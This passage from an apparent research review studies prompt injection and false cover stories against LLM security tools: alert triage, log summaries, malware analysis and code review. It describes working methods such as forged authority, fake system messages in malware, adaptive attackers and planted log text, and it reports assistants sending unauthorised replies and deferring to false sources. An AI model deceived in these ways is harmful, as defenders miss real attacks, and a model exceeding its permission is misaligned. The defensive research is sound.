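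Canale found that planted instructions had almost no effect on the models' verdicts. The simulator generated the same events with and without the instructions, and Canale compared the results. The instructions were fixed strings, including direct overrides, a fake tool call and a request to turn off alerting. They appeared in command lines, program paths, the titles of code changes and the reasons that employees gave for emergency access. The models' own instructions were to treat every field as untrusted.

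Canale first planted text in half of the writable fields. Gemini 3.1 flash-lite read the planted text in 13 cases and Gemini 4 in seven, and neither closed a case because of it. Canale then planted text in every writable field of the attacks. Flash-lite closed one attack because of the text but left open three that it would otherwise have closed. Gemini 4 closed none and escalated the cases with planted text as malicious.

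With only seven cases, a true success rate as high as one in three could still produce no successes. Canale also puts the background rate of changed verdicts at about 10%, so flash-lite's single closure could easily be chance. But a success rate near 83% would almost certainly have shown up even in so few cases.

Part of the difference comes from the planted text. Canale's strings were mostly barely disguised orders, which also failed against labels in Pandey and Bhujang's tests. They included little forged authority or forged structure, which did much better in those tests. The two experiments have consistent results for direct overrides, but their headline figures are less comparable than they seem.

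The choice of model matters too. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested log text meant to trigger commands on eight models, and its success rate ranged from 0% to 86.2%. Results also go out of date. Pandey and Bhujang wrote a simple program to imitate a language model's behaviour as described in earlier research. It predicted that direct overrides would make 92% of attacks look benign in the undefended version, but with the real model the figure was 0%. They suggest that developers have trained newer models to resist this well-known style of instruction.

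The analyst's wording can change the result just as much. Nakajima tested agents that investigate computers after a suspected break-in, using a forensic tool called Velociraptor. The attacker had already broken into a Windows machine and planted text in a scheduled task, a setting that starts a program at a chosen time. The text imitated both the end of the tool's data and an administrator's order to report no threat. Nakajima ran this attack 50 times for each combination of four models and four analyst prompts:

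| Analyst's prompt | Qwen3-235B | gpt-oss-120B | Gemini 2.5 flash | Gemini 2.5 flash-lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed steps and a fixed form | 0% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Concise evaluation | 100% | 34% | 10% | 44% |
| Brief review | 100% | 96% | 34% | 72% |
| Casual request | 98% | 74% | 0% | 88% |

With Qwen3-235B, the same planted text failed every time under one prompt and succeeded every time under another. Nakajima credits the first prompt's fixed answer format, which required a yes-or-no judgement, a confidence level, reasons and a list of suspicious tasks. But that prompt also told the model which steps to follow and what signs of attack to look for, either of which could have helped. The casual prompt wasn't always the worst, so formality alone doesn't explain the pattern.

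This seems to conflict with Pandey and Bhujang's constrained version, where a fixed form did not stop forged authority. But Nakajima's prompt made the model set out its reasons and list suspicious tasks, whereas Pandey and Bhujang constrained the output after the model had produced it. The planted text in Nakajima's test also demanded a specific sentence that did not fit the form. An attacker who knew the form might have done better, but the test did not examine this.

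Finally, success is measured differently across the experiments. Canale counted only closures that the planted text caused. Counting every closed attack would also have included the model's ordinary mistakes, which in Canale's other experiment would alone have produced a 41% success rate against flash-lite. Two of LogInject's four aims, extracting information and taking control of the output, don't require the model to misjudge an attack.

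An organisation can't assume that any of these percentages applies to its own tool. It would need to test its own model and prompts, with and without planted text, and repeat the test when either changes. Direct overrides were the easiest attacks to resist in the comparison, so it is also worth testing text that looks like an administrator's note or the end of a log, which may still mislead a tool that resists overrides.

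Defences against injection are also limited because, according to *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, they assume that the harmful text is an instruction. Spotlighting marks untrusted data so that the model can tell it apart from the developer's instructions. Its inventors reported that it cut the attack success rate from over 50% to below 2%, but warned that an attacker who learns a fixed marking scheme can imitate it. Another technique, DataSentinel, looks for text that can redirect a model, but a cover story contains no instruction for it to detect.

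### Skynet and Gaslight

Malware authors have also begun to plant such text in their programs. In early June 2025, someone anonymously uploaded a malicious program to VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files. The program, which its author had named Skynet, contained a message telling any AI model that read the code to forget its earlier instructions, act as a calculator and report that it had found no malware.

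Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes tests of the message on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1. It failed on both, and they continued with their original task. Check Point's *AI Evasion* reports that the company's own analysis system flagged the file as malicious and added that "the binary attempts a prompt injection attack".

Skynet looked unfinished. It collected private files but only displayed them on the screen, and it prepared resources that it never used. Check Point Research thought it might be a test or part of something larger, and could only guess why the author had included the message. The company described it as the first documented case of malware written to deceive AI-based detection in this way. Skynet is evidence that someone had the idea, and the message's failure is consistent with the laboratory results for direct overrides.

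The malware's author also took a risk by including the message. Developers of ordinary programs have little reason to tell an AI model that their software is harmless, so a planted instruction can itself reveal that a program is malicious. In Canale's test, Gemini 4 similarly escalated the cases that contained planted text.

SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) analyses a more complete program. It runs on Macs, gives its operator remote control and carries a component that can steal browser data, command histories and a copy of the file where macOS stores passwords. SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, attributes the program with high confidence to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea.

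Gaslight contains 38 fake system messages. Some report that the session has expired, the computer has run out of memory or disk space, or operations keep failing. Others give false warnings about injection and the results of the analysis. The text around them imitates the markers that an AI analysis tool might use to separate its own messages from the file. According to SentinelLABS, the messages are meant to make the model abandon the analysis, cut it short or refuse to continue.

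The fake messages serve the third aim, preventing a usable analysis, so they don't have to make the model classify a password-stealing program as harmless. They also use forged structure, the style that spoiled 96% of summaries in Pandey and Bhujang's test without defenses. A tool that handled Gaslight's text carelessly might therefore be vulnerable, although that test used log entries and a different kind of message.

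SentinelLABS did not show that the messages had deceived any model, and it reported no test of them against an AI tool. Its researchers examined the file without running it, because the operator separately supplies the settings it needs. They noted that the VirusTotal scanners that inspect files without running them still failed to detect Gaslight on 23 June 2026. This can't be credited to the fake messages, because a conventional scanner doesn't read them as a language model would.

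Some later accounts made stronger claims than SentinelLABS's findings support. The OECD's *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, states that the malware causes AI tools to misinterpret files or abort their analysis. The findings support only the claim that the malware was designed to do this.

SentinelLABS also mentions two related cases. Hades, malware that attackers distributed through the software supply chain, began with a fake prompt-injection header meant to confuse AI-assisted analysis. Leaked code from the Shai-Hulud malware contained a string intended to stop Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, from analysing it. Together with Skynet and Gaslight, these cases show that malware authors now plan for AI analysts. None of the four is a documented case of a company missing an attack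 because a model followed planted text.

### A failed login that pointed to the payroll computer

In the first of three examples in the LevelBlue demonstration, the consultant sent a web server a request with an instruction in the User-Agent field. The instruction told the model summarizing the logs to replace the sender's network address with a different one and not to mention the change. The model did so, and its summary attributed the request to the wrong computer. A second example used the name field of a failed login to a Linux server, with the same result.

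The third example used Windows, which records the user name and the domain (the name of the network the account belongs to) when a login fails. In a test, Windows recorded 120 characters in each field, although documentation that the consultant found limited user names to 20, which would leave little room for an instruction. The consultant didn't need a valid password, because a failed login was enough to create the record.

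The planted text instructed the model to change the name and address of the computer that had tried to log in. The summary then attributed the attempt to a machine called PAYROLL and recommended investigating the false address. An analyst who believed this might examine the payroll computer while the attacker continued elsewhere.

Each example shows one successful response, so the demonstration gives no success rate. LevelBlue does not name the models, and the consultant wrote the short instructions that told them to act as a SOC assistant. The examples show that the attack can work against a simple set-up, but not that it works against Security Copilot or any other Microsoft AI product.

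LevelBlue at first withheld the details of the Windows example and later named Microsoft as the vendor. The consultant had contacted Microsoft in case it had overlooked the length of the user name and domain fields. Microsoft's security response team decided that the issue did not qualify for an immediate fix under its public criteria for ranking flaws. According to LevelBlue, the decision concerned the length of fields in a Windows event, and a misleading AI summary was a possible consequence.

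### Whether a deceived summary is a vulnerability

Microsoft's decision has a reasonable defence. The Windows log recorded what the outsider typed, as it should. The outsider gained no access, and anyone who opened the original event could see the correct computer name and address as well as the planted instruction. If recording an outsider's text were itself a vulnerability, nearly every program that keeps a log would have one.

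Shortening log fields would also be a poor fix, because an attacker could use a web address or a User-Agent instead, and investigators would lose part of what an intruder had typed. Some developers have nevertheless limited the text that reaches their logs. PointGuard AI describes a flaw in OpenClaw, an AI agent program that logged parts of incoming connection requests without shortening them. If the agent later read those logs while troubleshooting, planted text could influence its suggestions. The project changed its code after researchers reported the flaw.

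The argument for calling it a vulnerability is that analysts ask for summaries so that they don't have to read every event. If they had to check each computer name against the log, the summary would save them much less time. In the Windows example, a person without a password changed what the defenders would read about an attack. Pandey and Bhujang argue that this can delay containing an intrusion even if the model can only write text.

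Google responded differently to a related flaw in Gemini Cloud Assist, an assistant that helps customers manage their cloud services. *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025), from the security company Tenable, describes how an outsider could send a request that left an instruction in a customer's log. If the customer then asked the assistant about that log, the instruction could lead it to present a convincing phishing link or misuse other services connected to Gemini. Tenable rated the problem medium. Google patched it, according to SecurityWeek, and Tenable's *The Trifecta* also lists it as fixed.

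The responses from Google and Microsoft are compatible. Tenable attacked a Google product that combined the log with the model's instructions and showed the result to a customer, so Google could change the assistant. The LevelBlue consultant reported the length of two Windows fields, and combined the log with an unnamed model in a separate test set-up. Microsoft could not repair a model that someone else had connected to its logs.

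The flaw is therefore better attributed to the tool that builds the prompt than to the log. If an outsider's text can change a computer's name in the tool's summary, the tool has failed at the task analysts use it for, and its vendor has good reason to treat this as a vulnerability. How urgently the vendor should fix it depends on how the summary is used. Analysts have a chance to notice the change if the summary is displayed beside the original event, but not if it feeds a ticket or determines whether anyone opens the event at all.

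## False explanations that contain no instruction

A triage model could be completely immune to prompt injection, never following an instruction in the evidence, and still be misled by a false explanation. For example, a thief who copies a customer database at night could type "approved migration" and an invented ticket number into the job's note. The note gives an innocent reason for the copy without instructing the model to do anything. The model has to decide how much weight to give that reason, because its task is to choose between innocent and criminal explanations. If it gives the note too much weight, it closes the alert.

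A cover story is a false explanation that contains no instruction, which distinguishes it from a prompt injection. The model correctly treats the text as evidence but accepts a false claim in it, so a defence that separates instructions from evidence does not prevent the error. Kumar and Chopra (2026) make a similar point in *Authority Bias in Language Models* about agents that read documents. An agent could refuse a document's request to override its instructions and still accept the document's false account of the task.

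### Why a model can't discard every innocent explanation

Most alerts have an innocent explanation, so the simplest defence, ignoring such explanations altogether, would not work well. Tsegai and colleagues describe an alert about an employee's email account, which had seven successful logins from one address in three minutes. In their system, the agent that proposes a verdict concluded with 95% confidence that this was an attack. An opposing agent objected that the records showed no failed logins and no login from outside the internal network, and that a mail program reconnecting would produce the same pattern. A judging agent accepted the objection, and the alert was indeed harmless.

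That explanation came from the server's own records, whereas a cover story rests on the attacker's word. However, an agent that discards every explanation somebody typed will also discard true ones. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and adds that the head of department has approved it. Such an agent would ignore the approval even if it were genuine.

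Engineers leave notes on real migrations too, and the ticket number in the note may be the quickest way to find the approval. The model can safely use the note to decide what to look up.

### A forged note from an administrator

Some planted text is harder to classify because it combines a claim with an order. For example, the thief might pose as the database administrator in a note, claim that the migration has approval, and ask the reader to close any related alerts.

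Researchers can classify such a note by testing its parts separately. If the verdict still changes without the order, the claim is enough and the note works as a cover story. If the verdict changes only when the order is present, the note works as a prompt injection, though the claim may make the order more persuasive. The forged authority markers in Pandey and Bhujang's log tests also combined an order with a false statement about who gave it, and the markers' success rate doesn't separate the two effects.

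Real attacks also combine false explanations with instructions. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. The email contained instructions, but also described earlier work that the user had supposedly requested and claimed that the assistant was authorised to do the task. It worked 50% of the time in testing. According to OpenAI, the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering (manipulating people through false pretences) more than simple orders to a model.

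Sources differ on what counts as prompt injection. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines the attack by its malicious instructions, yet one of its examples is an email whose "misinformation" leads an agent to share the user's bank statements. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) starts from a broader cause, in which the model mistakes the attacker's data for another component of its context, most typically an instruction. By this account, the forged note could be an injection even without the order, if the model took it for a genuine record from the administrator. An invented ticket number would not be an injection if the model recognised that the job's owner had typed it.

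The classification matters because many filters look for injection. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of work emails, and the two emails in each pair differed by only one clause. One claimed an authority that the user had not granted, such as a company policy that allowed the assistant to reply, and the other made a neutral request. They ran two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's injection filter, on all 8,400 emails and measured how often each version would rate a random email with the false claim as riskier than a random neutral one. The two versions scored 43% and 59%, where guessing would give 50%.

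Nothing in the email shows whether the user granted the authority, so a filter that reads only the email cannot identify which claims are false. Prompt Guard can therefore miss false claims and still perform well at the task it was designed for.

### How far a note should move the verdict

The weight that a piece of evidence deserves depends on how often attackers produce it compared with honest staff. In terms of odds, the rule is

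odds of an attack afterwards = odds before × (share of attackers who produce the evidence ÷ share of honest staff who produce it).

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. An alert with a 50% chance of being an attack has odds of 1 to 1, so the odds afterwards equal the likelihood ratio. The table applies the rule to the database copy, using invented percentages. The ticket check uses the company's change system, where staff record planned changes and their approvals.

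| Evidence | Attackers who produce it | Honest staff who produce it | Chance of an attack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A note giving a reason, correctly weighed | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| The same note, as a credulous model weighs it | 3% | 60% | 5% |
| A matching ticket in the change system | 2% | 90% | 2% |
| No matching ticket | 98% | 10% | 91% |

Attackers and honest staff write the note equally often, so it should leave the probability that the copy is malicious at 50%. The credulous model treats the note as 20 times more likely to come from honest staff, and so lowers that probability to 1 in 21, or about 5%. Its stated confidence that the copy is harmless would be about 95%, enough to meet even a strict confidence threshold for closing alerts.

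Suppose the company receives 200 such alerts, half of them attacks. The note appears in 60 attacks and 60 honest cases, and the credulous model closes all 120. Its estimates imply that about six of those are attacks, but 60 are. A tool that closes only the alerts with a matching ticket closes 92, of which two are attacks. A missing ticket raises the chance of an attack from 50% to 91%.

Even the ticket may not justify closing the alert. If a missed attack is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, closing the alert makes sense only when the chance of an attack is below 0.1%, and here it is still 2%. A matching ticket divides the odds of an attack by 45, so it justifies closing the alert only if the chance was already below about 4%.

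The calculation also shows why repeating a story should not make it more convincing. An attacker can write the same reason in the job's name, command line and note. If the model treated these as independent pieces of evidence, each three times as likely to come from honest staff as from an attacker, even odds of an attack would fall to 1 to 27, a probability of under 4%. But one person wrote all three texts, so if the first gives the model no information about whether there is an attack, the other two don't either.

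### What a claim costs to fake

The ticket is more informative than the note because it is harder to fake. Anyone who controls the service account can type a note in a few seconds. To produce a matching ticket, the attacker would need an employee's login and a second person's approval, or some way into the change system. The 2% in the table is the share of attackers who manage this. If 45% of attackers could do it, a matching ticket would leave a 33% chance of an attack.

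A claim that is easy to make can also stop being useful evidence once attackers have a reason to make it. Suppose that, in a company's past incidents, 5% of attackers and 50% of honest staff left a note. A model trained on those incidents could reasonably lower its estimated chance of an attack from 50% to about 9% when it sees a note. But once attackers learn that notes help to close alerts, they can write them as often as honest staff do, and a note no longer helps to tell the two groups apart. The model will continue to apply the old ratio until someone measures it again.

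Detail isn't a reliable sign of honesty either. A note that names a server, a team and a maintenance procedure seems to come from someone who knows the company, but an intruder can find such names after breaking in, and a language model can easily turn them into a convincing sentence. Detail becomes useful when someone checks it, because a false story with more details is more likely to conflict with the company's records.

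Attackers can also make their actions fit the false explanation. Security specialists call attacks that rely on legitimate tools already on a system "living off the land" (Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues, *Living Off the LLM*, 2025). *Living Off the Local Model* (2026) points out that these tools are inherently dual-use, so defenders have to look at how someone uses them and can't simply search for known malicious programs. A false claim of routine maintenance is more believable if the intruder uses the same tools as the maintenance team.

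Normal behaviour is harder to imitate than a normal explanation. In Canale's view, the only way to detect an attack that uses legitimate tools and valid credentials is to look for departures from each person's or service's usual behaviour. If the database's regular night-time job reads 50,000 rows and the customer table has 10 million, a thief who stays within the usual volume needs 200 nights to copy the table and risks discovery on each of them. Typing a false explanation such as "approved migration" takes the same effort however many rows the thief copies.

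### An attacker that revised its story after each verdict

Canale tested what happens when an attacker can keep changing the explanation. It used attacks in the simulated company with at least one field the attacker could write. A language model, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, played the attacker. It wrote text for those fields, saw only the verdict, and tried again if the alert stayed open. The attacker had up to eight tries against flash-lite itself and up to four against the stronger Gemini 4. A spending limit ended the Gemini 4 test after 28 of the 46 cases.

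Both models made mistakes before the attacker wrote anything, so Canale counted those cases separately and attacked only the others:

| | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack cases | 46 | 28 |
| Closed without any added text | 19 | 4 |
| Remaining cases that the attacker tried to close | 27 | 24 |
| Closed at the first try | 6 (22%) | 4 (17%) |
| Closed within four tries | 10 (37%) | 4 (17%) |
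| Closed within eight tries | 15 (56%) | not tested |

The successful texts gave no orders. They explained the activity as authorised work or a routine check, sometimes with a ticket number. The models had a standing instruction to distrust every field, but that mainly protects against following an order. The information Canale gave them included people's roles and working hours but no ticket system in which to look up the number, so the experiment tested how much weight the models give a claim they can't check.

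For flash-lite, some of the increase in the attacker's success over repeated tries may have come from rewording alone. In Canale's earlier test of planted instructions, about 10% of verdicts changed for reasons unrelated to the instructions. If every new text had an independent 10% chance of closing a case, regardless of its content, the attacker would succeed in 34% of cases within four tries and 57% within eight. The observed figures are 37% and 56%. The comparison is rough because the 10% probably includes changes in both directions. The first-try rate of 22% is harder to explain by rewording alone.

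Canale also replayed the texts against other models, which gives better evidence that their content mattered. One was the small Qwen model after supervised training on labelled alerts. It closed 28% of the attacks both without added text and with fixed strings that resembled instructions. With the texts that the adaptive attacker had written for the two Gemini models, including those that had failed, it closed between 36% and 40%. The pattern was weaker in a version with further reinforcement learning, which closed 15% without added text, 9% with the fixed strings and between 13% and 21% with the attacker's texts.

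Most attempts against the Gemini models failed. Flash-lite called the case malicious after 85% of attempts, and Gemini 4 did so after 81%. This doesn't prove that the false explanations made the models more suspicious, because the models had already declined to close these cases without them. A real attacker would leave a series of changing explanations for the same activity, and Canale suggests that defenders could treat these attempts as a sign of an attack.

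### Claims from a "verified source"

A cover story often cites someone else's authority, such as a team that supposedly approved the work. Kumar and Chopra measured the effect of such claims on trivia questions. They first asked each question normally, then repeated it with a note that a "verified source" had given a particular wrong answer. The note made seven of the eight models each abandon between 45% and 88% of the answers they had previously got right. The eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, showed no increase in wrong answers.

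The wording of the note also mattered. In the five models with public weights, a hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers and the "verified source" changed the most, even though the wrong answer was the same. Two studies of stated expertise report a similar pattern. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, found that three small models gave more weight to wrong hints on medical questions when the person giving them was presented as more expert. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) describes a similar effect across four levels of expertise in scientific, legal and medical tasks.

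Training a model not to flatter its users may leave this weakness in place. Most models in Kumar and Chopra's test were swayed less by a user who claimed to be an expert than by the verified source. The two effects also seem to be partly separate inside the models. In three models, the researchers identified patterns of internal activity linked to claims from a source and to claims from a user. Suppressing the source pattern reduced agreement with a wrong source by 64 to 78 percentage points, while suppressing the user pattern reduced it by at most 11. Claims in an alert are much like claims from a source, because they reach a triage model as part of the material it reads.

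However, the models in this experiment could already answer the trivia questions correctly, while a triage model usually has no independent information about whether a migration took place. That could make a triage model more dependent on the note, but the experiment doesn't show this.

A plain claim of authority can also have little effect. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave their emails to an assistant whose user had asked only for a summary, and measured how often it exceeded its permission by sending a reply. With Llama 3.3 70B, the false claim of authority raised the rate only from 49.8% to 54.0%. The rates were higher, at 85.1% and 88.2%, in a version of the same model trained to resist prompt injection, so the training didn't help with this mistake.

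People can partly defend against claims of authority through what psychologists call epistemic vigilance, which *Under the Influence* (2026) describes as monitoring other people's reliability and motives. For example, people find scientific research less credible when they learn that a private company paid for it. The equivalent in triage would be to ask who wrote the approval and what they would gain if the alert were closed. The owner of the suspected account always gains something, so their word should count for little.

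Models don't apply such scrutiny consistently. According to *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), six models reliably recognised fabricated statistics in isolation but treated them as valid when combining several sources. Some endorsed a source even after noting in their reasoning that its figures were fabricated. If triage models behave the same way, they could recognise a doubtful approval when asked about it directly but still rely on it when summarising 25 events.

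### Whether stronger models would be harder to fool

One could reasonably argue that the problem will shrink as models improve. OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person, but adds that using one may not always be feasible or worth the cost. Canale's results are consistent with that argument. After four tries, flash-lite had closed 29 of its 46 attacks (63%), including those it closed unprompted, while Gemini 4 had closed eight of 28 (29%).

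Much of this gap comes from mistakes the models made without any cover story. The attacker's first-try success rates of 22% and 17% are too close to tell apart in samples of 27 and 24 cases. The true rate for Gemini 4 could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 36%. It made no further closures in the next three rounds, which is encouraging, but the attacker was the weaker model, and a more capable one might have found better stories.

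Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian used a more capable attacker. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a frontier model at the time, wrote emails to an assistant that ran on the same model. The attacker had access to the assistant's instructions and could revise each email up to 15 times in each of three runs. It got the assistant to send an unauthorised message in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with under 1% for the original emails. Its most common method was to forge an earlier message in which the user seemed to give permission. These forgeries border on prompt injection, but they succeeded because the assistant treated a false account of what the user had said as true.

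When told to use only arguments, with no forged messages or claims of prior agreement, the attacker rarely succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6. It succeeded 79% of the time against the older GPT-5.2, although the attacker sometimes broke the rule. The emails with forged messages also worked against other models, in 89.3% of cases on GPT-5.2 and 63.3% on the newer GPT-5.4. This suggests that better models resist persuasion more readily than they resist false facts.

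Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models trained to reason before answering deferred to authority on factual questions when they lacked confidence. In one chemistry question, cited misinformation led a model to abandon its correct first answer. These models are now old, but if newer models share this weakness, it would affect triage in the uncertain cases where a model most needs outside information.

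Better reasoning also cannot remove all of these errors. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian consider two situations, one honest and one an attack, that look identical to the agent because it can't check the claim that separates them. The agent must then respond to both with the same probabilities. If it closes such alerts with probability c, it misses a share c of the attacks and needlessly escalates a share 1 − c of the honest cases, so the two error rates always add up to 100%.

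The proof doesn't show that such pairs always exist, because that depends on what the agent can verify. A stronger model may detect that a supposed migration reads the wrong tables, or look up a ticket that a weaker model would accept without checking. But if the agent has only the note, the best it can do is leave the alert at 50% and pass it to an analyst. The company then avoids missing the theft, but someone still has to find out whether the migration is real.

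## Misleading comments and large files in code review

An attacker can attach a false explanation to a program as well as to an alert. A language model that reviews code also reads the comments, so an attacker can try to change the model's verdict by adding misleading comments, which don't affect what the program does.

### What the model reads and the computer ignores

A review tool puts source code in a prompt and asks the model whether the code is malicious or contains a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit. The model has to work out from the text where data comes from, what the program does with it and where it goes. Some reviewing agents also run the code, which creates separate risks. Many tools review only a pull request, which is a programmer's proposed change, submitted as the altered lines with a title and a description.

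Suppose the thief from the earlier examples writes a script that sends the customer table to an outside server every night. The thief can describe the data in a comment as anonymous usage statistics, give the records a matching name in the code, and claim in the pull request that the change will speed up reports. The script still sends the same customer data. The thief can also put the script in the same file as a very large, genuine library, which is ready-made code that programmers reuse, so that the harmful lines make up only a tiny part of the file.

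A model misled by comments, names or descriptions reads the harmful lines but accepts a false account of them. In the library, the harmful part is too small a share of the text for the model to notice. Checking every claim against the code can prevent the first kind of error, but it doesn't help with lines the model has overlooked.

Hiding harmful code among harmless material is older than language models. In 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber showed that adding text from a popular video game to malicious programs made Cylance's AI-based antivirus product rate many of them as safe. The product compared features of files and could not understand an explanation, so the added text did not work by persuading it.

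### A hundred abusive scripts

In March 2026, researchers at Cloudflare (2026), which runs websites and small programs for its customers, found scripts for disguising internet traffic that contained thousands of lines of notices to AI reviewers, written in several languages. The notice Cloudflare published is a long assurance that the code is legitimate and safe. Cloudflare classes the notices as prompt injection, although the published one contains no instructions, unlike the message in the Skynet malware.

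To see whether such notices work, the researchers took 100 scripts that Cloudflare had already confirmed as malicious or abusive, about half of them for phishing. They inserted between one and 1,000 comments at random points and asked seven models for a verdict. The test took 18,400 calls to the models. (Seven models and 23 versions of each script would need only 16,100, and Cloudflare does not explain the difference.)

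The results seem to show that a light touch works best for the attacker:

| Comments as a share of the file | Verdicts | Scripts detected |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 789 | 67.3% |
| Under 1% | 2,528 | 53.3% |
| 1–10% | 822 | 77.0% |
| 25–50% | 283 | 97.9% |
| Over 50% | 439 | 98.9% |

Cloudflare concludes that a small share of comments nudges a model towards "benign" without arousing suspicion, while a large share gives the attacker away.

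### File size as the likelier cause

However, the rows of that table contain different scripts. Twenty comments are a large share of a short script but a negligible share of a file that contains a large library. The "under 1%" row must therefore contain many large files, and the rows above 25% mostly small ones. If the models already missed attacks in large files, the curve would appear even if they ignored every comment.

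Cloudflare also published the results by file size, which allows a fairer comparison because each row covers the same scripts with and without comments:

| File size | Scripts | No comments | 1 comment | 20 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
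| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

On average, the comments made almost no difference to detection. The average detection rate, weighted by the number of scripts in each group, was 66.8% without comments, 65.1% with one and 66.9% with 20. The largest change with 20 comments was 7.2 percentage points, in a group of three scripts.

File size alone could produce the fall to 53.3%. If the "under 1%" row contained all the scripts above 100 KB and none below, the models would have detected about 51% of them without any added comments. Cloudflare doesn't give the actual mix of file sizes, so the comments may still have had an effect, but the fall isn't evidence of one. The detection rates of about 98% have a similar explanation, because the models already caught 96% of the scripts under 500 KB without comments.

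The averages hide differences between models. One of the cheaper models detected 90% of the scripts without comments but only 67% with 20 comments. Another cheap model's detection rate rose from 65% without comments to 75% with 20 and 91% with 1,000. Across the seven models, 1,000 comments raised average detection from 68% to about 75%, so a very large number of safety claims seems to make models more likely to treat a script as suspicious.

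### Harmful lines in a file too large to read

The low detection rate for files over 3 MB is a much bigger problem than misleading comments. Cloudflare attributes it to dilution by library code, and says this happens even when the whole file fits in the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can read at once.

The results for the largest files don't show whether models are more likely to miss attacks in large files that they can read in full. The largest context window tested held about 2.8 MB, so no model could have read all of a file over 3 MB. The researchers shortened 47 scripts to make them fit. A model may have missed some attacks because it never received the harmful lines, which would be a failure of the tool that prepared the text. The large scripts may also have been harder to judge for other reasons, such as the type of abuse. A better test would put the same harmful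 lines in files of different sizes, all small enough for the model to read in full.

The model with the smallest context window, 376 KB, had the highest detection rate on the original scripts, at 90%. Only 67 of the scripts were 3 MB or smaller, so it must have flagged roughly 23 of the 33 larger ones after reading no more than about an eighth of each. It may have recognised something in the part it read, or it may flag most scripts whether or not they are malicious. The test included no harmless scripts, and a program that called every script malicious would have scored 100%, so the results don't show which explanation is right.

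Defenders can take the same precautions whether the cause is dilution or missing text. They can set aside unmodified copies of known libraries so that the model reads only the code the customer or contributor wrote. They should never accept a "benign" verdict on a file the model has read only in part. They also should not treat an unusable answer as a pass, because two of the strongest models sometimes returned garbled text or a refusal when given 1,000 comments.

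### Misleading comments on short programs

Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, tested the effect of comments separately from file size, using 100 short programs. These were typically 15 to 60 lines long, and each contained one known vulnerability. Eight models reviewed every program without comments and again with comments that, for example, cited an invented security audit. The study included 14,012 evaluations, some of which tested other comments, prompts and defences.

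The misleading comments had no statistically significant effect on any model. Detection went from 95% to 94% with Claude Opus 4.6, from 72% to 71% with Llama 3.3 70B and from 89% to 93% with DeepSeek Chat. Across the five commercial models, 14 detections became misses and 13 misses became detections, about what random variation would produce when each model reviews each version once.

The result is less precise than the large total suggests, because the main comparison for each model uses at most 100 pairs of reviews. If a model had lost five detections because of the comments and gained none, the p-value would have been 0.063, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Thornton's result therefore rules out a large average effect from these comments, but not a small one.

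The test also favoured the models. They could read the vulnerable lines themselves, whereas in alert triage a model may have no evidence about a migration except the attacker's note. Conventional scanners could detect every flaw, and comments may have more influence when a flaw is harder to see. The comments were also fixed, so the attacker could not revise them after a failed attempt.

### When the reviewer expects safe code

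People who expect a program to be safe may look less hard for evidence that it isn't, a form of confirmation bias. Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, measured something similar in six models, which they call a framing effect. They used 247 files with known vulnerabilities and 250 repaired files, and varied only what the prompt said about the code. The table compares a neutral prompt with one that firmly stated that the file was free of a particular type of flaw:

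| Model | Vulnerable files flagged, neutral | Repaired files flagged, neutral | Vulnerable files flagged, "no flaw" | Repaired files flagged, "no flaw" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 96.8% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 95.2% | 53.8% | 49.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 95.7% | 75.5% | 54.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.0% | 88.8% | 71.2% |

Under the neutral prompt, GPT-4o-mini flagged 97.2% of the vulnerable files but also 96.8% of the repaired ones, so it could barely distinguish the two. With the false statement, it flagged almost no files, and only 3.6% of the vulnerable ones.

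With the Claude models, the statement widened the gap between vulnerable and repaired files, from under 2 points to about 21 with Sonnet 4.5 and from about 8 to 18 with Opus 4.5. Both models missed more real vulnerabilities, but they dropped a larger share of their flags on repaired files. Not all of those flags were mistakes, since a quarter of the 240 that Alexopoulos and colleagues checked by hand pointed to a different, genuine flaw.

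*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern when the stated author of the code, the stated purpose of the review or the result of an earlier check changed. Across eight models tested on 435 vulnerable functions and their repaired versions, detections and false alarms rose or fell together by almost the same amount. The context therefore changed how often the models flagged code but hardly affected their ability to tell vulnerable code from repaired code.

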